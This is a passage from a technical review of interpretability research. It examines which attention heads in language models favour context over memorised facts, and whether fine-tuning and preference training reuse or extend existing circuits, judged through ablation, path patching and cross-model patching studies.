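The researcher can patch in either direction. Putting a head's output from the corrupted prompt into the normal run tests whether the model needs that head. Putting its output from the normal prompt into the corrupted run tests whether that head alone can restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two heads, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is sufficient, restoring one brings the answer back but corrupting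 one does no harm, so redundant heads are easier to find by restoring them.

Both ablation and ordinary patching measure a head's total effect, which includes whatever later heads do in response. Path patching isolates the effect along chosen connections. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, use it in three steps:

1. They run the conflict prompt and record the output of every head.
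2. They run a corrupted version, with an unknown-word token in place of the false capital, and record every head again.
3. They rerun the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

No other head can react in step 3, so none can compensate. (The MLP blocks can still react, because Jin and colleagues fix only the heads.) But this version misses heads that work through other heads. In the induction pair described earlier, the second head reads a mark that the first leaves on "London", so with the second head fixed, corrupting the first would change almost nothing.

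Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, deal with this by working backwards from the answer. They first look for the components with the largest direct effect on the answer, then for those with the largest direct effect on these components. This method finds connections as well as heads, but it takes many more runs.

Even a simple sweep of 336 heads on 1,000 prompts takes 336,000 runs. A gradient gives an estimate with less computation by calculating how sensitive the output is to every head at once. Jin and colleagues tried this first, but decided that a head's gradient mixes in the influence of other heads. They compared gradients with path patching by removing the heads that each method identified as causing the model's failure to follow the context. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, removing the heads identified by gradients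 raised the share of context answers from 53.7% to 63.2%, while removing those identified by path patching raised it to 97.4%.

Another method that takes little compute, called attribution, multiplies a head's output by the model's final matrix, which converts vectors into logits. The product is the amount the head adds directly to the logits for "London" and "Paris". Attribution requires no intervention, so it doesn't test whether the model relies on the head. Gupta and Gupta used a related method to find the heads that write most along their grounding direction at a chosen layer. In four models, none of the heads it selected were among the eight that ablation had found. When they removed the selected heads, the signal along the direction fell by .174, compared with an average of .141 for random sets of heads, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .36). The selection also depended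 on the layer they chose. They got heads in layers 19 to 21 when they measured at layer 21, and heads in layers 10 to 15 when they measured at layer 15.

The heads a search finds also depend on where in the prompt it intervenes. The model produces its answer at the last position, so changing a head only there leaves the processing of earlier text intact. But this misses heads that act earlier, such as the first head of the induction pair, which acts at the word "London". Intervening at all positions finds such heads, along with those the model needs just to understand the sentence. Gupta and Gupta, Basu and colleagues, and Trinley and colleagues all intervene at the last position, so their lists are biased towards heads that gather information there.

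### Context heads and memory heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that promote either the memorised answer or the one in the context. They told the model Pythia-1.4b that, for instance, the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. They used attribution on 200 such prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory, to pick two of its 384 heads. The head in layer 15 promoted the memorised city, and the head in layer 19 promoted the city in the context.

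They then multiplied each head's output by a constant. The best result came from multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7, which made the model give the context's city on 88% of all 62,992 prompts and the memorised city on 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect rather than just removing it, so the 88% overstates how much the model normally depended on that head. Scaling the context head had less effect. The memory head also promoted geographical words, and the intervention didn't always work on other tasks, so the head may specialise in places more than in memory.

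Jin and colleagues found the two kinds in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and named them "memory heads" and "context heads". Across eight models, removing the heads that worked against the context raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%, and removing those that worked against memory raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capital cities, but removing them also worked for other relations. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the share of context answers about official languages rose from 80.3% to 99.9%. Removing heads to increase memorised answers transferred less well. On questions about countries, GPT-2 XL's share of memorised answers rose only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

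A memory head doesn't necessarily retrieve anything from memory. Ortu and colleagues found that the most active heads attended to the false answer in the context, whichever answer they supported. The heads that favoured the true answer did so mainly by lowering the false answer's logit, and hardly raised the true one's. When the researchers multiplied a few heads' attention to the false answer, the model gave the true answer more often. Basu and colleagues saw something similar in newer models, where heads that normally locate the answer in the context still attended to it when the model answered from memory. So a head's attention to the answer in the context doesn't show which answer it supports.

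Jin and colleagues' experiments suggest that retrieval happens too. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, they blocked attention from the last position to the false capital, and the true capital became more probable, as we would expect if that attention had been supporting the wrong answer. Blocking attention from the last position to the country's name in the context made the true capital less probable. The model was apparently getting part of its memorised answer from information that earlier layers had added at the country's name.

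Models seem to rely on fewer heads to answer from context than from memory. In Basu and colleagues' experiments on Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, corrupting about 10 heads almost eliminated answers taken from the context. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads and on the MLP blocks, and the two groups had few heads in common. However, their memory prompts replaced the answer in the passage with something like a dash, so the results only show which heads the model uses for recall when the passage offers no competing answer. Dotsinski and colleagues tested prompts with a competing answer and found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where one head strongly favoured the false answer from the context while support for the true one was spread over several.

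Heads were much less specialised in that model than in GPT-2 small or Pythia 6.9B, where the reproduction confirmed the original results. The attention intervention also failed on subjects that were rare in the original prompts. More than half of those prompts were about vehicles, computers or electronics.

### Heads that change sides

The labels suggest that each head has a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, using two kinds of conflict about capital cities. The context was either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph with supporting evidence for the false answer, which a model is much more likely to follow. They zeroed individual heads and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer in the single-sentence conflicts. Then they removed the same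 heads in the paragraph conflicts.

| Head removed (layer, head) | Change in context answer's probability, single sentence | Same, coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +.18 | +.04 |
| 15, 6 | +.16 | +.08 |
| 9, 3 | +.13 | −.17 |
| 13, 5 | +.11 | −.13 |

Two of the four heads worked against the context when it was one sentence but supported it when it was a paragraph. Their weights were the same in both cases, and only their input from the residual stream differed. Li, Chen and Tong conclude that the same head can carry information from both the context and the model's memory.

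Interventions also interfered with each other. Li, Chen and Tong ranked interventions that each made the memorised answer more likely on its own in paragraph conflicts. Applying the best one raised that answer's probability from .03 to .12, and the best three raised it to .24, but the best ten raised it only to .14. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently than they did when tested alone. Their method works around this by choosing only heads that help in every type of conflict, recording those heads' outputs in an unmodified run, and adding scaled copies of those outputs in a second run.

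"Context head" is therefore best read as describing what a head does on a certain kind of prompt. A difference between two models' heads can be attributed to training only if both models were tested on the same prompts.

### Eight heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Gupta and Gupta ran the search on their starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The eight heads with the largest effects are L8.H3 (the dominant one), L13.H4, L6.H6, L2.H3, L15.H7, L27.H2, L15.H6 and L14.H0, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

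Removing the conflict heads together lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on average and reversed its sign on 84.3% of items. On a matched task that required only recall from memory, the same removal lowered it by 0.35 and reversed its sign on 0.8% of items, so the model doesn't need these heads to answer factual questions in general. Removing the heads that mattered most for recall lowered the logit difference by 6.79 on the recall task but only 1.90 on the conflict task. Removing the eight conflict heads also reduced the signal along the grounding direction by 0.638, more than removing any of 100 random sets of eight heads did. Gupta and Gupta don't mention testing the heads on held-out items, but effects this large are unlikely to come from a lucky selection.

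These heads may be induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. In a prompt such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. Pierre Curie's area of work is", an induction head could complete the repeated sentence by copying "medicine". Consistent with this, Dotsinski and colleagues found that replacing the repeated sentence with a question markedly lowered the false answer's logit in the models they studied.

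Yet only one of the eight Qwen heads is among the model's ten strongest induction heads, and the two most influential rank 188th and 333rd out of 336 by induction strength. Working only at the last position doesn't explain this, because the second head of an induction pair would promote "medicine" there. Self-repair might explain it. If Qwen has many induction heads that can replace one another, removing any one of them would have little effect, and the eight would tend to be heads without a backup. Or the model might copy the answer by its meaning. Trinley and colleagues distinguish heads that repeat an exact token from heads that retrieve a concept, and a test built on repeated tokens could miss the second kind.

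The heads are also in unexpected positions. Jin and colleagues found context heads in the middle and later layers, but L2.H3, L6.H6 and L8.H3 are all in the first third of Qwen's 28 layers. These early heads may not copy the answer at all. In GPT-2 XL, the last position first collected information about what the question was asking, and only later layers fetched an answer. If Qwen needs a head for the first step, removing it would cause a large drop because later heads would lack the information needed to find the answer. Gupta and Gupta haven't worked out what L8.H3 reads or writes, so this is a guess. In Qwen2.5-3B, six of the top eight heads are in layers 19 to 24 of 36, much closer to where Jin and colleagues found theirs.

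## Comparing the heads before and after training

The eight heads above come from the starting checkpoint. Gupta and Gupta repeat the whole search in each trained model. They remove each head in turn, rank the heads by the drop in the logit difference, and then compare the new top eight with the old one. Removing only the original eight from the DPO model could show whether it still needs them to follow the context, but it would miss any other heads that DPO had brought in.

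Matching heads by position works because every trained model began as a copy of the same checkpoint. For example, L8.H3 in the DPO model is the checkpoint's L8.H3 with adjusted weights. Separately pretrained models have no such correspondence because each started from different random weights.

### How many heads match

The table gives the number of heads that each trained model's top eight shares with the top eight of its starting checkpoint.

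| Training arm | Qwen2.5-1.5B (336 heads) | Qwen2.5-3B (576 heads) | Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer reward | 8 | 8 | |
| GRPO, evidence prompt | 8 | | |
| SFT without conflicts (control) | 7 | 8 | |
| SFT, KAFT mixture | 7 | | |
| SFT on conflicts | 7 | 8 | |
| DPO | 7 in each of four runs | 8 | 7 |

Gupta and Gupta did not search the other three GRPO arms, each of which gained less than .02. Seven shared heads out of eight gives a Jaccard index of 7/9, or .78, which is above the .6 threshold Pandere and colleagues set for high overlap.

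To see how unlikely this is by chance, suppose that the DPO model's list were eight heads drawn at random from the 336. There are $\binom{336}{8}$ possible lists, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Only one of them matches the checkpoint's list completely. A list that shares exactly seven heads leaves out one of the original eight and includes one of the 328 others, which can happen in 8 × 328 = 2,624 ways. The probability of sharing seven or more is therefore

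$$\frac{8 \times 328 + 1}{\binom{336}{8}} \approx 7.1 \times 10^{-13}$$

Two random lists would share 0.19 heads on average. For the 3B model, the probability of matching all eight heads by chance is 1 in $\binom{576}{8}$, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The match between the lists is clearly not due to chance, but nobody would expect the important heads after DPO to be a random set. DPO adjusts the weights of a working model, so the old heads could easily stay important even if new ones joined them. The lists could also match because certain heads rank highest on any task, whether or not it involves a knowledge conflict.

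### Heads that several tasks share

Some heads serve several tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to name Matthew as the recipient. In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them. When they took the top 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from the prompt and copy it.

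Overlap was lower for tasks with less in common. The circuit for predicting a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732 had 18 components, only three of which were also in the circuit for names and four in the circuit for colours. The circuit for recalling a capital city, when the answer isn't in the prompt, shared four of its 16 components with both copying tasks. All four were "mover heads", which copy information from the token they attend to into the output, and the capitals circuit had only seven mover heads in total. So a head that promotes "London" on the France prompt might work in much the same way when the model recalls a capital from memory.

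Even unrelated tasks can appear to share a circuit. Li and Subramani compared six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, or by 5.4 points more with a different method of finding circuits. MLP blocks account for much of this sharing. In Llama-3.2-3B, they made up 14 of the 17 components that belonged to all six circuits. The other three were heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and two attended to whatever tokens the current task required. Listing only heads therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

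Li and Subramani also found that circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task. Two tasks can use different parts of the same block or head, so they can share a component without sharing a computation. Likewise, a component that a model uses both before and after post-training may not perform the same computation each time.

### Recall as a control task

Gupta and Gupta also run the same search on a matched task that requires only recall from memory. In both the 1.5B and the 3B model, the top eight heads for recall include none of the top eight for conflicts, so the search doesn't simply return the same heads for every factual question.

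On its own, the lack of shared heads is weak evidence that the two tasks rely on different mechanisms. Two lists of eight heads drawn at random from 336 would have no head in common 82% of the time, and different heads can do the same job. In GPT-2 XL, Merullo and colleagues found no overlap between the ten most important heads for names and the ten for colours. Yet five of the heads for names behaved the same way on both tasks. Four promoted the token they attended to, and one suppressed it.

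In the ablations described earlier, Gupta and Gupta removed each task's heads and tested both tasks. These ablations are more informative because they measure how much a task needs the heads rather than whether the heads appear on a list. Removing the conflict heads did only about 5% as much damage to recall as removing the recall heads (0.35 against 6.79).

The separation is less clean in the other direction, since removing the recall heads lowers the conflict score by 1.90, or 28% of the drop from removing the conflict task's own heads. That score is the context answer's logit minus the memorised answer's, so removing heads that only retrieved the memorised answer should have raised it. The drop suggests that some recall heads support the context answer when there is one, either directly or through later heads. That would fit the finding of Li, Chen and Tong that one head can work for either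 source.

The earlier comparison with 100 random sets of eight heads also rules out the possibility that losing any eight heads would have weakened the grounding signal as much, although 100 draws can't support a p-value much below .01.

Repeating the DPO training tests whether the result depends on one random seed. Each of the four DPO models shares seven heads with the checkpoint, so any two of them must share at least six. Gupta and Gupta don't identify the head that drops out. If it is the same one every time, DPO may consistently change how the model uses it. If it varies, the heads ranked around eighth may simply have similar scores, so that small differences between runs determine which ones are in the top eight.

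### The GRPO models match too

The number of top heads a model shares with the checkpoint doesn't track the size of its gain. The two GRPO arms in the table share all eight, although their average gains were only .006 and .017, while DPO gained .092 and shares seven. SFT without conflicts gained less than SFT on conflicts but shares as many heads. At 3B, DPO raised the update rate on ConFiQA by .599 and all eight heads stayed the same, so models with the same top heads can behave very differently.

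The overlap is therefore good evidence that the old heads remained important after training, but it doesn't show that they produced the gain. DPO changed something that GRPO did not, and that change must be missing from the lists. The heads may contribute more than before, their inputs may have changed, or later components may respond to them differently.

If training doubled the effect of every head, the ranking would stay the same and the overlap would be perfect, so a ranking can't show whether the old heads became stronger. To test that, we need to compare the size of each head's drop before and after training. Gupta and Gupta plan to release the 30 largest drops for every arm they searched, which would allow this comparison for the heads that matter most.

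The GRPO result is still useful as a control because it shows that the search finds the same heads again in a model whose behaviour has hardly changed. If the GRPO lists had shared only four heads with the checkpoint, we couldn't have trusted a low overlap for DPO either. The comparison lacks the opposite control, a model known to use different heads after training, so it is hard to know how reliably the search would detect a new circuit.

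### Heads below eighth place

The cut-off at eight can also hide new heads. Suppose that removing the eighth-ranked head lowers the conflict score by 0.5, and that DPO adds ten new heads whose removal lowers it by 0.3 each. If their effects add up, removing all ten would lower the score by 3.0, but none of them ranks in the top eight, so the overlap is still eight out of eight. This could plausibly happen, since fine-tuned Llama models use larger circuits to track objects, and new heads can appear after reasoning training.

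A longer list would include some of these heads. Two random lists of 30 heads, one from each model, would share only 2.7 on average, so a high overlap would still be well above chance. If DPO had brought in many heads of moderate strength, the overlap should fall as the lists get longer, and by more than it does for the GRPO arms.

Another option is a rank correlation across all 336 heads, but most heads barely affect the conflict score, so their order is largely noise. If two models agreed exactly on the top eight and ordered the other 328 at random, Spearman's rank correlation would average only about .07. A low value would therefore not be evidence of new heads. Correlating the drops themselves gives more weight to heads with large effects, so it could miss many new heads with small effects.

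The most direct approach would be to subtract each head's drop before training from its drop after training and rank the heads by the difference. A head whose drop rose from 0 to 0.3 would score 0.3, whatever its original rank. Removing all the heads whose drops grew would then test whether their combined effect accounts for the gain.

### How much the search itself varies

A difference between the lists of heads found before and after training is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two searches of the same model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies this variation in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. Its figures are for circuits made of edges, so they don't apply directly to lists of heads, but similar problems could affect a head search.

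One source of variation is the sample of prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and searched for a circuit with each. They found noticeably different circuits with a standard method, which estimates an edge's importance by averaging gradients over small steps from a corrupted prompt to the normal one, with equal weight on each step. Weighting each step by how much the edge's activation changed produced circuits that were as stable or more stable. Gupta and Gupta remove heads instead of using gradients, so they avoid errors from this averaging, but their ranking could still change with a different sample of prompts.

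The wording of the prompts matters more. Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied how GPT-2 small handles subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The books on the table" with a plural verb. Their sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them, although a person would consider it all one task. One circuit promoted plural verbs on its original prompt but singular verbs when they patched it into another prompt. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can be phrased in countless ways.

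High overlap in one prompt format doesn't rule out new heads in another, which is a serious limitation for the DPO result. CounterFact prompts are bare text to continue, whereas ConFiQA prompts give a passage and a question in a chat format, so the model might use different heads for each. DPO's gain at 1.5B was also more than four times as large on ConFiQA as on CounterFact. Yet Gupta and Gupta report only one list of eight heads per model, not one for each format.

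Searching a mixture of formats wouldn't solve the problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that existing methods return a single circuit when a dataset mixes two tasks that a model handles differently. That circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour well even though it combines two mechanisms. The paper's proposed remedy is to group the prompts by how the model processes them and find a circuit for each group.

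The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task and model, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of only .23. Circuits for two different tasks had an index of .56 when the same method found both. An overlap between two models is therefore interpretable only if the researchers used the same method on both, as Gupta and Gupta did. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against presuming either reuse or its failure in a new experiment, which seems right given how much the results depend on the setting.

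### Retrieval heads in pretrained and chat models

All the overlaps so far come from training that started with an instruction-tuned checkpoint. The closest evidence on the earlier step, from a pretrained model to a chat model, is about a different behaviour, finding a piece of information in a long text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence (the "needle") in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. In one example, the needle said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

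They gave each head a retrieval score based on what it attended to while the model wrote its answer. A head gets credit for a needle token if the model is producing that token and the head attends to it more than to any other token in the text. The score is

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head gets credit for}}{\text{all tokens in the needle}}$$

A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores .9. Over about 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads averaged above .1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head.

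Wu, Wang and colleagues then compared the heads' scores across related models, including Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version. Both tuned versions had gone through SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scores had a correlation above .8 between a pretrained model and its descendant, but below .1 between models from different families. So the heads that read from long texts were largely in place before post-training. A correlation of .8 still leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so some heads may have changed considerably.

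This comparison measures only attention, so it doesn't show whether a model needs a given head. In a separate experiment, Wu, Wang and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the highest scores, and every model they tested then scored below 50 out of 100 on finding the needle. Masking random heads did much less harm. With its retrieval heads masked, one model recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge instead of giving the needle's answer, eating a sandwich in the park. The masking is causal evidence that retrieval heads matter within a model, but the evidence that the pretrained and chat versions share them is correlational.

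Newer models depend on such heads too. Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a record of a similar past task while it worked through a simulated household chore. The record raised its score from 45.5 to 70.9. Masking the ten heads that attended most to the useful parts of such records removed most of that gain, while masking random heads had little effect. But Hong and colleagues didn't compare the model with its pretrained version.

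Neither study involved a knowledge conflict. Wu, Wang and colleagues chose needles that the model couldn't have learned in training, so there was no memorised answer to override. Post-training could leave all of a model's retrieval heads in place and still change whether the model outputs the answer they retrieve or a memorised one. Testing for that would require removing heads one at a time from both the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version, and running both models on the same conflict prompts.

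### "Truthful heads" from Vicuna to LLaVA

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tracked attention heads through a longer series of training stages. Vicuna-7B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA2-7B, and LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT are versions of Vicuna that also accept images. For each head, Choi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the head's output on a context, question and answer whether the answer was truthful or hallucinated. The head's "Truth Score" is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

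Across the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, the probe scores of a language model's heads correlated at .77 to .98 with those of its image-reading descendants. When Choi and colleagues used different datasets for the two models, the correlation between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants fell to between .51 and .64. For Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, it was only .04 to .08. But these correlations are weaker evidence of reuse than a match between heads that researchers found by removing them, because a probe can detect information in a head's output that the model may not use.

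Choi and colleagues suggest that the scores persist because fine-tuning barely changes the weights. The average difference between the attention weights of Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants was about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. They add that the changes were concentrated in early layers, while 80% of LLaVA-1.5's top 20 truthful heads were in layers 10 to 31. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because those layers make up 69% of the model. An even spread would have put about 14 of the top 20 heads there, and they found 16.

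Small changes in weights may well explain why heads keep their roles, but they don't imply a small change in behaviour. Across ten of Gupta and Gupta's trained models, the correlation between how far the weights moved and how much the behaviour changed was .54, which could be chance with so few models. The weights moved further in both SFT control models than in either DPO model, although DPO had the larger effect on behaviour.

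The causal test in Choi and colleagues' work is an intervention they call TruthProbe. It multiplies the output of each head by

$$g = 1 + \lambda \cdot \text{norm}(S)$$

where $S$ is the head's Truth Score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Heads with high scores therefore contribute more relative to the rest. If descendants inherit the useful heads, scores from the parent model should also improve the descendant.

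The results were mixed. With scores from LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna's accuracy at recognising hallucinated answers rose from 38.9% to 48.5%, but guessing would get about 50% on this two-way judgement. With scores from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction-tuned version rose from 34.9% to 37.4%. On a test of whether an object appears in a photograph, using scores from Vicuna, LLaVA-NeXT rose from 87.7% to 88.3% and LLaVA-1.5 fell from 86.9% to 86.7%.

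These experiments show that reweighting a descendant's heads by its parent's scores can change its answers and sometimes improve them. But TruthProbe adjusts all the heads at once, so even an improvement doesn't show which heads a model depends on, or that parent and descendant rely on the same ones.

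## Running the old circuit in the new model and patching between the two

Finding the same important heads before and after training shows that the old heads still matter, but not where the improvement comes from. To find out, researchers can run the old circuit on its own in the trained model, or copy parts of the trained model into the earlier one and check whether the earlier model improves. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did both in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for entity tracking, specifically working out which object is in which box. In this task, the prompt doesn't compete with anything the model has memorised, so the results don't measure context faithfulness, but researchers could use the same methods to test it.

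### A circuit for finding objects in boxes

Each prompt describes seven boxes in phrases such as "The apple is in Box F", then ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them, such as "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Because the unfinished sentence reverses the order of object and box, the model can't find an identical stretch of text earlier in the prompt and copy what came next, as an induction head would.

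Llama-7B, a pretrained model with 1,024 attention heads, got 66% of these prompts right. Prakash and colleagues compared it with three models fine-tuned from it. An early version of Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations with users, got 67%. Goat-7B got 82%, although it was fine-tuned on arithmetic problems that didn't mention boxes. Goat's developers had used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. To check whether LoRA mattered, Prakash and colleagues trained the third model, FLoat-7B, on the same arithmetic problems without it. FLoat also got 82%.

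They then used path patching to find the circuit in Llama-7B, working backwards from the answer. The search found four groups of heads, which pass information along in this order:

1. Five Structure Readers act at the first "F" and collect information about the phrase around it.
2. Twenty Position Detectors act at the second "F" and use that information to work out where in the list the right object is.
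3. Seven Position Transmitters carry this position to the last token of the prompt.
4. Forty Value Fetchers, also at the last token, use the position in their queries, attend to "apple" and raise its logit.

The paper counts 72 heads in total, but only 67 are distinct, because some act at more than one token and belong to more than one group.

Prakash and colleagues named the groups of heads mostly from a patching test. They took the outputs of some heads on a second prompt, with different boxes and objects, and put them into the model's run on the first prompt. If the heads carry the object itself, the model should name the object from the second prompt. If they carry the box's letter, it should name the object in the first prompt's box with that letter. If they carry a position, such as second in the list, it should name the object at that position in the first prompt. The Value Fetchers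 carried the object, and most of the Position Detectors and Transmitters carried the position. The Structure Readers carried none of the three, so their name is based only on what they attend to.

### Running Llama's circuit in the fine-tuned models

To run the circuit alone, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average and kept all the MLP blocks. Circuit faithfulness, the ratio defined earlier as $F(C|M)/F(M)$, is the accuracy that remains divided by the accuracy of the whole model. For Llama's circuit in Goat, it is

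$$\frac{.73}{.82} = .89$$

The table also gives the accuracy of a second, larger circuit, which they found later by repeating the search in Goat.

| Model | Whole model | Llama's 72-head circuit alone | Faithfulness of Llama's circuit | Goat's 175-head circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | .66 | .66 | 1.00 | .77 |
| Vicuna-7B | .67 | .65 | .97 | .76 |
| Goat-7B | .82 | .73 | .89 | .81 |
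| FLoat-7B | .82 | .72 | .88 | .79 |

Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position got almost nothing right, so the scores depend on which heads remain. Prakash and colleagues conclude that Vicuna uses roughly the same circuit as Llama, while Goat and FLoat contain that circuit but need other components to reach their full accuracy.

A faithfulness of .89 overstates the old circuit's share of the improvement, because the ratio also counts what Llama could already do. If the circuit had worked no better in Goat than in Llama, its faithfulness would still have been .66/.82, or .80. Fine-tuning raised the whole model's accuracy by .16 and the old circuit's by .07, so the circuit alone reproduces a little under half of the gain. In FLoat it reproduces .06 of the .16. Some of these circuit gains may come from the MLP blocks rather than the heads, since the runs used the fine-tuned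 MLP blocks.

The same caution applies to any study of context faithfulness that reports this ratio. If the starting model already follows the context on more than half of its decided answers, its circuit would score high in the trained model even if training had added an entirely separate circuit for the remaining answers.

### The circuits with 175 heads

When Prakash and colleagues repeated the whole search in Goat and in FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads in each. Both have the same four groups, acting at the same tokens, and the additional heads do the same kinds of work as the original ones. The paper describes the larger circuits as approximately supersets of Llama's. Of Llama's 72 heads, 54 appear in the same group in Goat's circuit, and 54 do in FLoat's. (Some of the others changed groups. Five of Llama's Value Fetchers are among Goat's Position Transmitters, for example.)

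The paper that researchers often cite for the reuse of old mechanisms also found that more than twice as many heads took part after fine-tuning. It concludes that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism and added components to it. In terms of the four possibilities set out at the start, Goat combines stronger old heads with new ones.

Some of this growth in circuit size could come from the choice of cut-off rather than from fine-tuning. Path patching ranks the heads but doesn't determine how many to include. Prakash and colleagues started with the top 90 in Llama and the top 200 in each arithmetic model, then removed heads that contributed less than 1%.

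Some of the additional heads may have been useful before fine-tuning. In Llama, Goat's circuit scores .77, higher than the full model. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some of Llama's heads make the right answer less likely, and that averaging their outputs improves accuracy. But Llama's own circuit also leaves such heads out and scores only .66, so the heads that Goat's circuit adds seem to help even with Llama's original weights. FLoat's circuit gives a smaller improvement in Llama, to .69.

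None of these circuits is complete. After losing all 40 of its Value Fetchers, Llama still got 19% of prompts right, slightly above chance, whereas its circuit alone got none right. FLoat still got 51% right after losing all 68 of its Value Fetchers. Both models must have other heads that fetch objects, or backups that take over when the usual heads are missing. A head that appears in the circuit only after fine-tuning could have been one of these backups beforehand.

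### Patching activations from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find which step of the mechanism had improved. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. The cross-model version uses two models and one prompt:

1. Run Goat on a prompt and record the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt, and replace the outputs of the same heads, at the same tokens, with the recorded ones.
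3. Let Llama compute everything else with its own weights, and check whether it now gives the right answer.

They patched one group of heads at a time. Llama became as accurate as Goat when given Goat's Value Fetcher outputs, and as accurate as FLoat when given FLoat's. Patching the Position Transmitters also raised Llama's accuracy substantially, though by less.

The patch's success is good evidence that the two models encode objects and positions in compatible ways. If fine-tuning had made the heads write their information in a form that Llama's later layers couldn't use, the patch would have lowered Llama's accuracy.

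The patching result is weaker evidence that the original heads produced the gain, because Prakash and colleagues chose the patched heads from Goat's circuit rather than Llama's. Of the 56 Value Fetchers they patched from Goat, at most 27 belong to Llama's circuit, so at least 29 are additional. The result shows that the outputs of the original and additional heads together are enough to produce the gain. Patching only the original heads would have tested reuse more directly.

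The patch also does not show that fine-tuning changed the Value Fetchers. They are the last group in the chain, so their outputs in Goat already reflect any improvement in the position information they receive and any change in how earlier layers represent "apple". The patch could recover the whole gain even if the Value Fetchers' own weights had stayed the same. The result for the Position Transmitters suggests that at least some of the improvement arises before the last step.

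Other researchers have since patched heads individually, which would make it possible to separate old heads from additional ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) applies the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It patches one head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model, at every token of the prompt, and measures how far the base model's activations move in a direction associated with misalignment. But a head could score highly on this measure without changing any answer, so a study of context faithfulness should also check which answer the patched model gives.

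### Moving the weights instead

To test whether training changed a head itself, researchers can copy the head's weights from the trained model into the original model. The head then computes its output from the original model's residual stream. If the model still improves, at least part of the improvement comes from the head's own weights. If it improves only when researchers patch in the head's output from the trained model, the change probably happened in an earlier component that feeds the head.

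In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this method for facts that a model learns in fine-tuning. They object that activation patching overwrites whatever had reached the patched point, so a researcher can't tell whether a component extracted information or merely passed it on. They fine-tuned four models on which actors appeared together in invented films. They then ran each pretrained model, swapping in the fine-tuned weights only while it processed certain tokens.

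Switching on the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the prompt's last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Switching them on everywhere else left the model about as bad as before fine-tuning. At the last token, part of the improvement came from the MLP blocks in the final layers, which transplanting attention heads would have missed.

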